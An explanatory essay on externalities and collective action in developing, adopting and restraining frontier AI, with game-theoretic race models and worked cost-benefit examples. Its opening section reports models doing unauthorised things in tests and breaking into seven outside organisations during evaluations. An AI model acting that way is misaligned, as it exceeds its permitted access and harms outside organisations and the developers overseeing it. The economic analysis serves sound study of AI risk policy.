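# Externalities and Collective Action in Decisions to Adopt or Restrain Advanced AI

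## Who decides about advanced AI and who bears the consequences

An externality is a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on people other than the decision-maker and is not reflected in what the decision-maker pays or earns. Smoke from a factory is the textbook case. In a collective action problem, parties acting in their own interest produce a result that all of them like less than one they could reach together. Both ideas come from economics and political science, and both apply to advanced AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. A few companies build these models, many firms and public bodies use them, and governments can promote or restrict them. The people who make these decisions often bear only part of the resulting harm and receive only part of the benefit, which can lead to too much AI, AI too soon, or too little AI.

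### One release decision

Suppose a company has built a model that completes long tasks better than anything it has sold before, but that sometimes does things in tests that nobody authorised. The company can release the model now or test it for three more months. OpenAI faced a choice much like this in September 2026 over GPT-6.1 Astra. It held the model back, and its head of safety systems said that this version "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026).

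If the company releases now, it earns three months of revenue and stays ahead of rivals. Its customers, perhaps including a laboratory looking for a drug, get a better tool sooner. Rivals lose sales, and anyone whose computer systems the model breaks into, or whom a criminal attacks with its help, is also worse off. A serious incident could hurt other developers too. Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, warned investors before its stock-market listing that such an incident involving anyone's frontier AI could bring "public backlash, and sweeping regulatory responses" that hurt its business, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

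If the company waits, most of these positions reverse. Possible victims are safer, rivals catch up, and the company forgoes income. But the delay also harms some outsiders. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues for slower development but also recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. A patient in that position is harmed by a delay and has no say in the decision.

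Three more months of testing will protect outsiders only if the company can contain the model while it tests. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that one of their models had broken into other organisations, seven in all, during tests or evaluations. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the cases.

It is hard to tell how much waiting costs the company that does it. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had put off training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei called this a substantial concession, since American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, yet the company's shares closed 15.9% higher that day, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A sceptical blog post, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, points out that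 index funds had to buy the stock at that day's close, so nobody can tell how much of the rise was due to the announcement. One day's price is weak evidence, but it counts somewhat against the idea that investors punish every week of restraint.

### Three decisions, four decision-makers

The decision to develop AI covers both training more capable systems and releasing them on the market. Firms and public bodies make the decision to adopt when they choose to use AI in their own work. The decision to restrain means holding back development or adoption, whether one's own or someone else's. A developer can restrain itself, an official can restrain developers and adopters, and a state can impose restraint by law or by treaty with other states. One organisation may have several of these roles, such as a health ministry that both buys AI systems and approves them.

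| Decision-maker | What it stands to gain | What it risks | Who else is affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Revenue, a lead over rivals | Lawsuits and lost trust if a model does harm; lost ground if it waits | Victims of accidents and misuse; people waiting for a cure or a better tool; other developers |
| Adopter | Lower costs, faster work | Errors and security breaches; lost ground to competitors that adopt first | Customers whose data leak; workers; people who would get a better or cheaper service |
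| Official | Credit for safety or for growth | Blame for a visible accident; complaints from industry | Everyone under the rule, including those who miss a benefit and never learn of it |
| State | Economic and military strength | Falling behind a rival state; accidents at home | People in other countries; later generations |

*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models firms that deploy AI under the threat of cyberattack. It sets the social damage from a breach at (1 + e) times the firm's own expected loss, where e is outsiders' loss as a fraction of the firm's. Suppose a breach has a 2% chance of happening and would cost the firm $10 million and outsiders another $5 million. The firm counts only its own expected loss of $200,000, while the total expected loss is $300,000. A firm that compares its savings with the smaller number will sometimes deploy a system that does more harm than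 good.

States face a similar problem. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a government may face a trade-off between developing AI capability domestically and adopting safety measures that slow that development, especially when it believes that other countries are not taking comparable measures.

### The basic concepts

The break-ins during testing are externalities because a developer ran the test and another organisation suffered the intrusion. Internalising such a cost means making the decision-maker bear it, and therefore count it. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies this idea to catastrophic risk and concludes that firms collect the gains from frontier development while the costs of that risk do not enter their release decisions. This is too strong if it means that developers count none of the cost, since a catastrophe would also hit their own staff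 and shareholders, which gives them reason to count some of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* expects less private spending on safety where harms are spread across many people, delayed or hard to trace to their source.

Some of the benefits also go to people other than the decision-maker. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes safety techniques that one company publishes and others then adopt. The company that paid for the research receives only part of its value, which is a reason to expect too little safety research.

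A public good is something that everyone can enjoy whether or not they contributed to it, and that one person's use does not diminish. A lower risk of global catastrophe from AI is a public good. Some global public goods depend on everyone's effort, while others depend only on the best or the weakest effort. *Cognitive Debt* (2026) offers a less obvious example, a population's ability to check what AI systems produce. Everyone benefits from this ability, and it declines as individuals let AI think for them. Free-riding means enjoying a public good while leaving others to provide it, as a developer does when it keeps to its own release schedule and leaves caution to its rivals.

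A collective action problem arises when everyone can free-ride. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the standard AI example, in which one company shortens its safety tests to ship earlier and the others match it. They all end up with less safety than they would prefer and about the same relative positions as before.

The remaining terms concern who decides on whose behalf. A principal delegates a decision to an agent, who has their own interests and information. Anthropic's shareholders are principals whose agents have unusual freedom, if thezvi is right in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that a special class of share will let the founders largely run the company indefinitely. Public choice is the economic study of politics, which assumes that voters, officials and lobbies respond to incentives as buyers and sellers do. It includes Mancur Olson's explanation of why small groups with large stakes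 organise more easily than large groups with small ones. An official has a reason to refuse permission if the press would blame them for an AI accident but nobody would blame them for a treatment that came late.

### Why the people affected cannot bargain

Externalities would do little damage if the people concerned could strike a deal. Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, showed why with a cattle-raiser whose animals stray onto a neighbour's crops. Suppose a third animal would destroy another $3 worth of crops a year. If the cattle-raiser is liable for the damage, he adds the animal only when it brings in at least $3 more than his other costs. If he is not liable, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to keep the herd at two, and he gives up that money if he adds the animal. The third animal costs him $3 in both cases, so the herd is the same size, and the liability rule affects only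 who pays whom.

Coase also held that harm of this kind is reciprocal, because preventing harm to one party harms another. Protecting the crops means producing less meat. In the release decision, protecting possible victims deprives other people of three months' use of the model. The sensible aim is to avoid the more serious of the two harms.

The argument assumes that bargaining is free, which Coase called very unrealistic. The parties have to find one another, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that everyone keeps to it. With advanced AI, all of these steps fail. A catastrophe could strike billions of people, including some who are not yet born and cannot make an offer. The living do not know how much risk a particular release adds, and each of them would do better to let others pay the developer to wait. Outsiders also cannot check whether a developer keeps its word. Tech Trenches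 observes of Anthropic's six-week delay that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the day training begins. Patients who would gain from an early release also cannot find each other and pool their money to buy it, so all they can offer the developer is what they will later spend on the product.

Coase argued that where bargaining is expensive, the initial allocation of rights affects what happens, because the parties cannot correct a bad allocation by trading. It therefore matters a good deal whether a developer may release a model unless someone stops it, or must first obtain permission. Coase thought that government regulation could do better than the market where a nuisance, such as smoke, affects a great many people. But he saw no reason to presume that it would, since a fallible administration under political pressure writes the rules, and he allowed that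 doing nothing is often the cheapest course.

### Two games between developers

Although billions of people cannot bargain, a handful of developers perhaps could. Whether they would keep a bargain depends on what each gains by breaking it. In a simple case with two developers, each can either race, developing as fast as possible because the other does, or hold back so that safety work can keep up. The numbers below measure how good each outcome is for a developer.

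| | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 each | 3 each |
| One races alone | Racer 4, the other 0 | Racer 2, the other 0 |
| Both race | 1 each | 1 each |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer whose rival holds back gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If the rival races, the developer gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better by one point whatever the rival does, so both race and get 1 each, though each would have got 3 if both had held back. Trust does not change this, because a developer that is certain its rival will hold back still gains by racing.

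The stag hunt changes only the lone racer's payoff, which is now 2. Each developer does best by matching its rival's choice, so mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable. Which outcome they reach depends on how much each trusts the other to hold back. If a developer thinks its rival will hold back with probability q, holding back is worth 3q on average and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q. Holding back is therefore the better choice when q is above one half.

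*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* names two motives for racing. "Greed" is the lone racer's payoff minus the payoff from mutual restraint, and "fear" is the payoff from mutual racing minus the lone restrainer's payoff. Fear equals 1 in both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, but greed equals 1 in the first and −1 in the second. Inspections that let each side see what the other is doing can ease the worry about restraining alone, which may be enough in a stag hunt. A prisoner's dilemma also requires removing the gain from cheating, for instance with a penalty. *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* makes the same distinction between situations where individual and collective interests diverge and those where they converge, and finds collective action generally easier when they converge.

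Sources disagree about which game developers are playing. According to Fudan University's summary of an Anthropic report, a laboratory that paused alone would fall behind and achieve little for safety, which supports the lone restrainer's payoff of 0. Amodei's account implies a somewhat higher payoff. He writes that recruits choose Anthropic for its responsible practices and that competitors then copy those practices. He is not a neutral source, but the mechanism is plausible. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the lone racer's payoff of 4. It sets out the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, then objects that advocates of racing underrate the dangers, may overrate the prize, and overlook that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If the objection holds, the lone racer's payoff could fall below the 3 for mutual restraint, and the game would no longer be a prisoner's dilemma.

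*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses payoffs that make racing look better for both players in any single round. Two players who both cut safety get 2 each per round, while two careful players get 1 each. But the risk accumulates over the whole race. Players who are always careful expect a total of 59 each, and players who never are expect 68 × (1 − p), where p is the chance that the accumulated risk wipes out their winnings. Mutual racing is therefore worse than mutual caution once p exceeds 9/68, or about 13%. Two developers who believe p is 5% would expect 64.6 each from racing and prefer it to mutual caution, while two who believe it is 30% would expect only 47.6 each and prefer caution.

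### Bad incentives and mistaken beliefs

A developer that estimates the risk at 5% when it is really 30% needs better evidence, such as results from harder tests or reports of failures elsewhere. But if a developer already knows the risk is 30% and races anyway because most of the loss would fall on other people, more evidence won't change its decision, so its incentives have to change.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a stark version of the incentive problem, in which two developers compete to deploy artificial general intelligence and both know how much a catastrophe would cost them. Each would lose the same amount in a catastrophe whether it deployed first or its rival did, so that loss doesn't affect its choice between the two, and even doubling it would slow neither developer. A penalty that fell only on the developer that deployed an unsafe system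 would slow them.

Anthropic told prospective investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, so ignorance of the danger is a poor explanation of this company's conduct, at least. But a sentence among the risk factors does not show how likely management thinks such an outcome is, and thezvi reads the same document as playing the danger down. Amodei says he believes AI can be built safely and that Anthropic would stop if it concluded otherwise. His disagreement with people who want to halt development is therefore partly about facts, and changing his company's incentives would not settle it.

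Beliefs and incentives are usually hard to separate in real decisions. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers voiced concerns, which looks like evidence correcting a belief. But it announced the delay the day before AI executives were to meet the president, when the industry was under pressure to answer for its models. Incentives also affect beliefs, since a company that profits from an early release has a motive to find ambiguous test results reassuring.

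The same distinction applies where people use too little AI. A hospital that rejects a diagnostic system because it overestimates the error rate needs trial results. Another hospital may know that the system outperforms its doctors but reject it because it expects courts to treat a machine's mistakes more harshly than a doctor's. Further trials would not change that decision, and the patients whose illnesses its doctors miss would still bear the consequences.

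## How much harm and benefit a single developer takes into account

A developer weighs only its own gains and losses, so even without rivals it can release a model that does more harm than good, or refuse to build one that would be beneficial overall. Competition adds pressure to hurry.

### The private test and the social test

Suppose a developer has finished a model and must decide whether to release it. The release passes the private test if g > p × l, where g is the developer's own gain, p is the probability of a catastrophe and l is the developer's own loss if one occurs. It passes the social test if G > p × L, where G and L are the total gain and loss for everyone, including the developer.

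Suppose a developer would gain $20 billion from releasing a model, and everyone together would gain $400 billion. A catastrophe would cost the developer $1,000 billion, counting the value of the company and the lives and property of its owners and staff, and would cost the world $500,000 billion. If the release has a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the developer's expected gain is $20 billion − $5 billion = $15 billion, so it releases the model. The expected result for society is $400 billion − $2,500 billion, a loss of $2,100 billion.

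The developer stops only when the probability reaches 20/1,000, or 2%. Society would want it to stop at 400/500,000, or 0.08%. At any probability between those two levels, the developer releases a model that the world would be better off without.

The developer ignores benefits to others as well as harm to them, and the two omissions partly cancel. It counts 5% of the gain (20 of 400) and 0.2% of the loss (1,000 of 500,000). The first share is 25 times the second, so the developer's stopping point is 25 times too high. If it counted 0.2% of both, it would stop where society would.

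If the developer had not yet built the model, building it would cost 30, and the probability of catastrophe were only 0.01%, the developer would expect to lose 10.1 (20 − 30 − 0.1) and would decline to build it. Society would expect to gain 320 (400 − 30 − 50) if the model were built.

| Decision | Probability of catastrophe | Developer expects | Society expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release a finished model | 0.05% | +19.5 | +150 |
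| Release a finished model | 0.5% | +15 | −2,100 |
| Release a finished model | 3% | −10 | −14,600 |
| Build the model at a cost of 30 | 0.01% | −10.1 | +320 |

This developer would lose 10 even on a model that was certain to be safe, so reassurance about risk would not persuade it to build, and somebody would have to pay it. The same company can therefore be too reluctant to start a project and, once it has spent the money, too ready to release the result.

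### How much of the benefit the developer keeps

William Nordhaus estimated that innovators in American business outside farming kept about 2.2% of the benefit from their innovations in the decades after the Second World War, according to *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research. Innovators captured about 7% of an innovation's value in its first year. That share then shrank by 20% a year as patents expired, competitors copied the idea and better products arrived, so by the tenth year it was below 1%. Most of the rest went to customers through lower prices.

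A developer that kept 2.2% of the 400 in the example would gain 8.8, and would stop at a probability of 0.88% instead of 2%. Keeping less of the benefit makes the developer more careful about release, though its stopping point is still 11 times society's. The smaller share also makes it less willing to build, since it would now lose 21.2 on the project before counting any risk.

Nordhaus's figure is an average over very different industries, so it is a poor forecast for any one AI company. Weather forecasters keep almost none of the gains from their work, because their knowledge is public, while drug companies with strong patents may keep a large fraction. He saw some evidence that computing and software firms kept even less than older industries, since information is expensive to produce and cheap to copy. That probably applies to AI developers whose rivals are only months behind, but a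 developer with a lasting lead could keep much more. The estimate also has no bearing on whether AI's benefits exceed its dangers, because it covers only how the gains from higher productivity are divided and leaves out losses from catastrophes.

A developer's decision also depends more on the share of value it expects to keep than on the share it eventually keeps. Nordhaus calculated that the roughly $6 trillion rise in the value of technology stocks in the late 1990s would have made sense if the firms could capture 90% of the value they created. His own estimates supported a rise of only about $400 billion. A developer as optimistic as those investors would build and release more than one that expected to keep 2.2%.

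A developer can lose part of the value of its safety work to its customers, as well as to rivals that copy its techniques. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a provider that sells access to a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers but the provider's does not. The provider decides how much to spend on safety before it bargains with the agencies over fees. Suppose extra safety training would cost the provider 6 and save the agencies 10. If bargaining splits the saving equally, fees rise by only 5. The provider would lose 1, so it skips the training, even though the industry as a whole would have gained 4.

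In Tsoy's model, by contrast, competition generally makes the agencies themselves spend more on safety than would maximise their industry's profit. The model covers ordinary errors that more training data can reduce, but not catastrophes.

### How much of the harm comes back to the developer

An unsafe product hurts the company that makes it through lost sales, a damaged reputation, fines and lawsuits. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) predicts that companies will spend too little on safety where harm to other people does not have one of these consequences for the company. A pedestrian hit by a self-driving car, for example, may never have been a customer and so could not respond by taking their business elsewhere.

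Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe a possible "mismatch between company incentives and socially optimal levels of AI risk mitigation". Their example is a system that makes intimate images of people without their consent, which causes the victims psychological and social harm that isn't included in the cost of developing the product. They class this as a market failure and say that such failures persist even when good evidence about the risks is available. They write that market dynamics "may" create the mismatch, and they do not estimate how far real companies fall short.

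The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), notes, however, that a developer could lose its users' trust by releasing risky models, which may give it a stronger long-term reason for safety than short-term competition suggests. In the example, a valuable reputation raises the developer's own loss, l. But to lower its stopping point from 2% to society's 0.08%, l would have to rise from 1,000 to 25,000, or $25 trillion, which is far more than any company is worth.

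### What a lower risk of extinction is worth

The world's loss of 500,000 was an invented number. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) uses standard economic tools to value the part of the actual loss that would fall on people alive today. Jones, a Stanford economist, starts from the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from what people will pay to reduce small risks. If each of 1,000 people would pay $10,000 to avoid a 1-in-1,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. American government agencies use a similar figure.

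By the same reasoning, an average American would pay 1% of $10 million, or $100,000, to avoid a 1% risk of death. That is more than a year of output per person in the United States, about $85,000, but it buys protection for the person's remaining years, perhaps 40 or more. If the danger will come once in the next 10 to 20 years, Jones estimates that paying 5% to 10% of income each year could be appropriate.

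That sum assumes the money removes the whole risk. To allow for spending that works less well, Jones derives a rule for the best amount. The ratio of safety spending to consumption should equal the product of three numbers:

- the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, for which he takes 0.01 as a cautious value
- the risk itself, here 1%
- the value of a life measured in years of consumption, about 180 ($10 million divided by $56,000).

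The product is 1.8%, so even on these cautious values it could be worth spending nearly 2% of GDP a year.

Jones's full model adds diminishing returns. In the baseline, there is a 1% risk of extinction after ten years if nobody spends anything. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending one year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. For small amounts, the best share of GDP to spend is roughly the value of the removable risk minus a correction for how well spending works. A life is worth about 120 years of consumption by the time the danger arrives, because people are ten years older and Jones discounts the future slightly. The removable risk is 0.5%, so its value is 0.5% of 120, or 0.6. The correction is 1 divided by (0.5 × 10), or 0.2, which leaves 0.4, or 40% of GDP. The approximation doesn't hold for a share this large. The exact solution is 15.8% of GDP a year,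 which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

| Change from Jones's baseline | Best spending, % of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8 |
| Initial risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3 |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2 |
| Money can remove 20% of the risk at most, instead of 50% | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk, instead of 50% | 7.2 |
| Life worth $5 million instead of $10 million | 8.3 |
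| Danger 20 years away instead of 10 | 10.2 |
| One future generation counted as well | 29.5 |

Spending nothing is best if the risk is small enough or money does little to reduce it. In the baseline case, either lowering the initial risk to 0.1% or making spending five times less effective would make zero the best amount. Jones also ran the model ten million times with values drawn from wide ranges. The best share of GDP to spend averaged 8.1% and was at least 1% in 65% of the runs, but it was zero in a third of them. These percentages depend on the ranges he chose, such as an initial risk anywhere from 0% to 2%, so they are not the odds that safety spending would be worthwhile. The weakest input is how much risk a given sum removes, which Jones assumes without data to estimate it.

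One per cent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year. Jones told his own business school, Stanford GSB (2026), that the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

Gans reports in *i think we will be ok* that the economist Judy Chevalier has questioned the $10 million value of a life. She calculated that society's spending on protection against asteroids implies a value of about $750,000. With that value and Jones's other baseline assumptions, the best amount of spending is zero unless the initial risk is at least three times higher. Many researchers think the risk is that high. In a survey that Jones cites, the median AI researcher put existential risk at 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Asteroid spending is also a doubtful guide to what people want. Protection from asteroids is a public good, so governments may spend too little on it for the same reasons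 that they may spend too little on AI safety.

Jones assumes that somebody will develop AI, so his calculation concerns safety spending and does not settle whether development should go ahead. In earlier work, he found that relatively large risks of extinction can be worth taking if AI also reduces mortality. Placing a high value on lives strengthens both the case for AI that cures diseases and the case for protection against AI that kills.

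On Jones's figures, a developer takes into account very little of the total harm. Suppose 10,000 people own the company or work for it. At $100,000 each, they would together pay $1 billion to remove a 1% risk of death. The roughly 340 million people in the United States would pay $34 trillion. Jones writes of "huge externalities" from what AI laboratories do, and thinks the outcome without intervention is almost certainly inefficient.

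### Future people and foreigners

Jones's baseline leaves out everyone who has not been born. Andrew Leigh, an economist and a minister in the Australian government, discusses them in the Australian Treasury lecture *The economics of human extinction* (2026). Future people have the most to lose from extinction, but they cannot bargain, vote, buy insurance, sue for damages or stop buying a developer's products. Their interests affect a decision only if somebody living chooses to care about them.

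How much future people should count is a moral question. On a person-affecting view, extinction is terrible for those it kills but does not harm the people who never exist as a result. On the total view, it also destroys the value of all the good lives that would have followed. Leigh leans towards giving future lives some weight and objects to discounting them as economists discount money. He points out that at a discount rate of 5% a year, Christopher Columbus's life would be worth more than those of all 8 billion people alive today.

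Future people would also benefit from AI, so ignoring them does not always make a developer more reckless. People born a century from now lose very little if a delay of a few years only postpones a cure, but they could lose a great deal if the technology is never developed.

A government leaves out effects on foreigners for a different reason. When it funds safer AI, the money comes from its own budget and other countries can free-ride, as Leigh points out. Suppose one country would receive 100 of the 400 gain in the earlier example and suffer 50,000 of the 500,000 loss. A government that counted only its own residents would allow the release if the probability of the loss were at most 0.2%. This limit is much stricter than the developer's 2%, but two and a half times what the whole world would accept. The same government would also refuse to spend 120 on building a perfectly safe model,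 although the world would gain 280 after that expense.

### Would developers avoid a catastrophe that killed them too?

Some people reject this argument in the case of extinction, because extinction would kill the developers too. They accept that AI has external costs and benefits, as any technology does, but think a developer that understood the danger would have a strong selfish reason to avoid it. They see the main problem as ignorance, since nobody can predict what widespread use of AI will do over decades, and they favor research more than taxes as the remedy.

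A developer does take some of the harm into account. In the example, only its own stake of 1,000 keeps it from releasing the model once the probability of extinction reaches 2%. Without that stake, it would release the model at any probability. If the chance of extinction were 10% and the developer knew it, the private and social tests would both rule out release.

At lower probabilities of extinction, fear for his own life restrains a developer much less than counting everyone's lives would. A founder who would gain $100 million from a release and values his own life at $10 billion, a thousand times the official American figure, would still accept a 1% chance of extinction. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* contains the same result in a model where failure would ruin two parties, though in reality the second party is the rest of humanity. Suppose deployment costs the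 first party 10 and has a 90% chance of going well, and each party loses 100 if it goes badly. The first party counts its own ruin in full and deploys if success is worth more than (10 + 10)/0.9, about 22. Deployment benefits the two parties together only if success is worth more than (10 + 20)/0.9, about 33. The first party would therefore deploy a system worth 30, although the pair would be better off without it.

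The developer would also survive most disasters. At $10 million a life, the 500,000 in the example corresponds to about 50 million deaths. That is less than 1% of the world's population, so the people who run the company would probably survive. They might lose little more than the company itself, which is worth far less than the damage. For smaller accidents, *The Security Cost of Intelligence* shows that the risk of breaches can lead a firm to use less AI, but still more than is best for society.

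Ignorance is a serious problem, but it is partly a result of the externality. Suppose a perfect test could tell the developer whether its model was one of the 0.5% that would cause a catastrophe. The test would raise the developer's expected payoff from 15 to 19.9, so the developer would pay at most 4.9 for it. Society's expected payoff would rise from a loss of 2,100 to a gain of 398. A test that cost 50 would therefore be well worth buying for society, but the developer would not buy it. Beliefs also affect who makes the decision. People who think AI is very dangerous are probably less likely to start a company that builds it, so those in charge may be more optimistic than the average expert, and most of the harm from any mistake falls on others.

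People who agree on the probabilities can also disagree about whether to take the gamble. In *Hedging the Singularity* (2026), a sudden leap in AI can either raise or lower a household's share of the economy, and the household cannot insure itself by buying founders' stakes or shares in private AI companies. Suppose a household that lives on $60,000 a year faces an even chance of $120,000 or $15,000. The average is $67,500, but many families would refuse the gamble. A founder with a large fortune and shares that would rise sharply in the good case might accept it. If households are sufficiently averse to risk, they would veto AI development even when it was efficient for society as a whole, in the sense that sharing the gains could leave everyone better off. If founders decide, development may go further than most people want.

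## Why competing developers go faster than they would jointly choose

Even a developer without rivals ignores most of the harm it could do to others when it decides how fast to go. Rivals give it another reason to hurry, because whoever arrives first wins customers, investors and influence that would otherwise go to someone else. Developers deciding separately each pursue this gain, called the contest incentive, although they would disregard it if they decided together because it does not increase the total available to them all.

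The extra speed is sometimes useful. The developer in the earlier example refused to build a nearly safe model because it expected to lose 10.1, although society would have gained 320. It would have built the model if it had also expected to take 11 from a rival. The same incentive speeds up work on dangerous models.

### An early model of the race

Much of the later work starts from *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed level of skill and chooses how much precaution to take, from 0 to 1. Precaution slows a team down, so its score is its skill minus its precaution. The team with the highest score wins, and its level of precaution is the probability that its AI is safe. If the AI is unsafe, every team gets nothing.

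Suppose each team's skill is a random number between 0 and 1, no team knows its own skill or any other team's, and a team gains nothing if another team wins. If a team reduces its precaution by one percentage point, its chance of winning rises by about one point, but any win becomes one point less likely to be safe. The two effects balance when precaution equals the chance of winning, which is one half with two teams and one fifth with five. The probability of disaster is therefore 50% with two teams and 80% with five.

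Information about skill raises the probability of disaster here. If each of two teams knows only its own skill, it sets its precaution at half that skill. The more skilled team wins, and since its skill averages two thirds, its precaution averages one third and the probability of disaster is 67%. If both teams know both skills, the leader takes only as much precaution as its lead allows. The lead also averages one third, so the probability is again 67%.

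Large differences in skill make the race safer. If skill ranged from 0 to 2, two teams that knew neither their own skill nor their rival's would take every precaution, because cutting corners would seldom decide the race. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* adds a pledge to share the winnings to the model and finds that firms often have more reason to sign when they know more about their rivals, so information is not harmful in every version of the model.

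### What a developer demands for a month of delay

In the 2016 model, only the winner's system can do harm. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Texas A&M University economist Gan (2026) gives every developer its own system, and any of these systems can cause a catastrophe that wipes out all the developers' prospects. The model covers a "takeoff period" that starts with an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer puts 5% of its computing power into safety research and chooses how to split the rest between making its models more capable and serving customers.

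A developer that goes slower knows more about safety by the time it reaches each level of capability, because safety research continues. But it also spends more months holding a dangerous system. Gan calls the net reduction in danger from one more month the "value of a month", V.

He measures danger as cumulative hazard, H, which adds up the risk over the months. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). If V is 8.3%, a month's delay by all developers lowers H by 0.083. If the probability of catastrophe starts at 75%, H is about 1.39, and the delay would lower the probability to about 73%.

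A racing developer accepts another month of delay only if

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

The symbols, with the values in Gan's main example, are:

- N is the number of developers, here 3.
- r is the monthly discount rate, the fraction of its value that a payoff loses by coming a month later, here 0.25%.
- κ is the contest sensitivity, here 0.075. A month's lead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by e^κ, or about 1.08, and a year's lead multiplies them by about 2.5.
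- π is the prize's share of everything the developers will own at the end, here 0.5. Each keeps a business worth B whoever wins, and the winner also gets a prize worth 3B. The three businesses are worth 3B together, so the prize is half of the total.

The formula comes from the choice facing one of the three developers when it considers a month's delay while its rivals carry on. Its system accounts for a third of the industry's danger, so the delay removes only V/3. The developer gives up 0.25% because its payoff comes later. Its chance of winning also falls by 0.075 × 1/3 × 2/3, or about 1.7 percentage points, so with a prize of 3B it loses 0.05B. The developer expects to own 2B (its business plus a one-third chance of the prize), so this loss is 2.5% of its expected wealth. It accepts the delay if V/3 is at least 0.25% + 2.5% = 2.75%, which means that V must be at least 8.25%.

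Under a common rule, all three developers would delay together, so nobody's odds would change and all of V would count. They would accept another month of delay whenever V was at least r, or 0.25%. The racing hurdle is that 0.25% plus 0.50% for the hazard externality and 7.5% for the contest incentive. This adds up to about 8.3%, or 33 times the hurdle under a common rule.

Such a large difference in hurdles produces very different speeds:

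| Three developers | Hurdle, % a month | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Hazard externality removed, contest kept | 2.75 | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Contest removed, hazard externality kept | 0.75 | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
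| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | – | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The share of the danger that comes from the contest depends on which of the two causes is removed first. Removing the contest first lowers the probability of catastrophe by 63 percentage points, which is 91% of the 69-point reduction that a common rule would achieve. Removing the hazard externality first lowers the probability to 33%, and removing the contest then accounts for only 39% of the 69 points. The average of the two shares is 65%. The order matters because the causes multiply each other. A developer that counts only a third of the danger it adds behaves as if every private gain from speed, including the gain in the contest, were three times as large.

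Gan's common rule maximises only the developers' joint profit. It leaves out the people whom a catastrophe would harm, which is a reason to go slower still. It also leaves out patients and customers, who would wait over four years longer for the most capable systems than under racing. By this calculation, the developers would be better off together at a much lower speed, but the best speed for society could be lower or higher.

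### What the numbers rest on

All of these figures describe an assumed scenario. The 18 months, the 75% and the three developers come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose the discount rate and the prize share. He also set the racing speed by assuming that racing developers put 50% of their computing power into capability research, then chose κ to make this their best choice. At 50%, V is 8.3%, and discounting and the hazard externality account for 0.75%, so the contest accounts for the rest.

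The contest's large share is therefore partly a result of the method. If developers hurry for some other reason, such as underestimating the danger, the fit still attributes their haste to the contest. Nobody has measured κ, and halving it without refitting the model lowers the probability of catastrophe under racing from 75% to 49%.

Beliefs about the danger matter even more. If racing carried only a 10% probability of catastrophe, V at 50% research would be 0.63%, which is below the 0.75% from discounting and the hazard externality. Developers would then put more than half their computing power into research even with no prize. Below a probability of about 11.8%, no value of κ fits the assumed speed. The survey medians of 5% and 10% mentioned earlier are lower than that, though Gan points out that estimates for a full-speed takeoff should be higher than those that do not assume one.

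At a 25% probability of catastrophe, which he treats as a cautious lower case, a racing developer's hurdle is 1.7% a month, still 6.9 times the hurdle under a common rule. A common rule would lower the probability of catastrophe to 3.8%. The contest accounts for 69% of the gap if removed first and 20% if removed second. The average is 44%, so the hazard externality is the larger cause at this level of risk.

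The fit also fails if the takeoff period would last less than about 13 months at full speed. A short takeoff concentrates the same danger in fewer months, so a developer avoids more exposure by hurrying through them. In an 18-month takeoff, the benefit of an extra month's safety knowledge is 10.8% and the harm from the extra exposure is 2.6%. In a 9-month takeoff, the benefit is about the same, at 11.0%, but the harm rises to 6.4%. A developer whose rivals chose 50% would then do better either by nearly stopping or by going as fast as it could. Short takeoffs are hard to dismiss, because the median forecasts Gan cites for this period run from 9 to 18 months. If κ stays at 0.075, developers in a 9-month takeoff put 95% of their computing power into research, and the contest still explains most of the gap.

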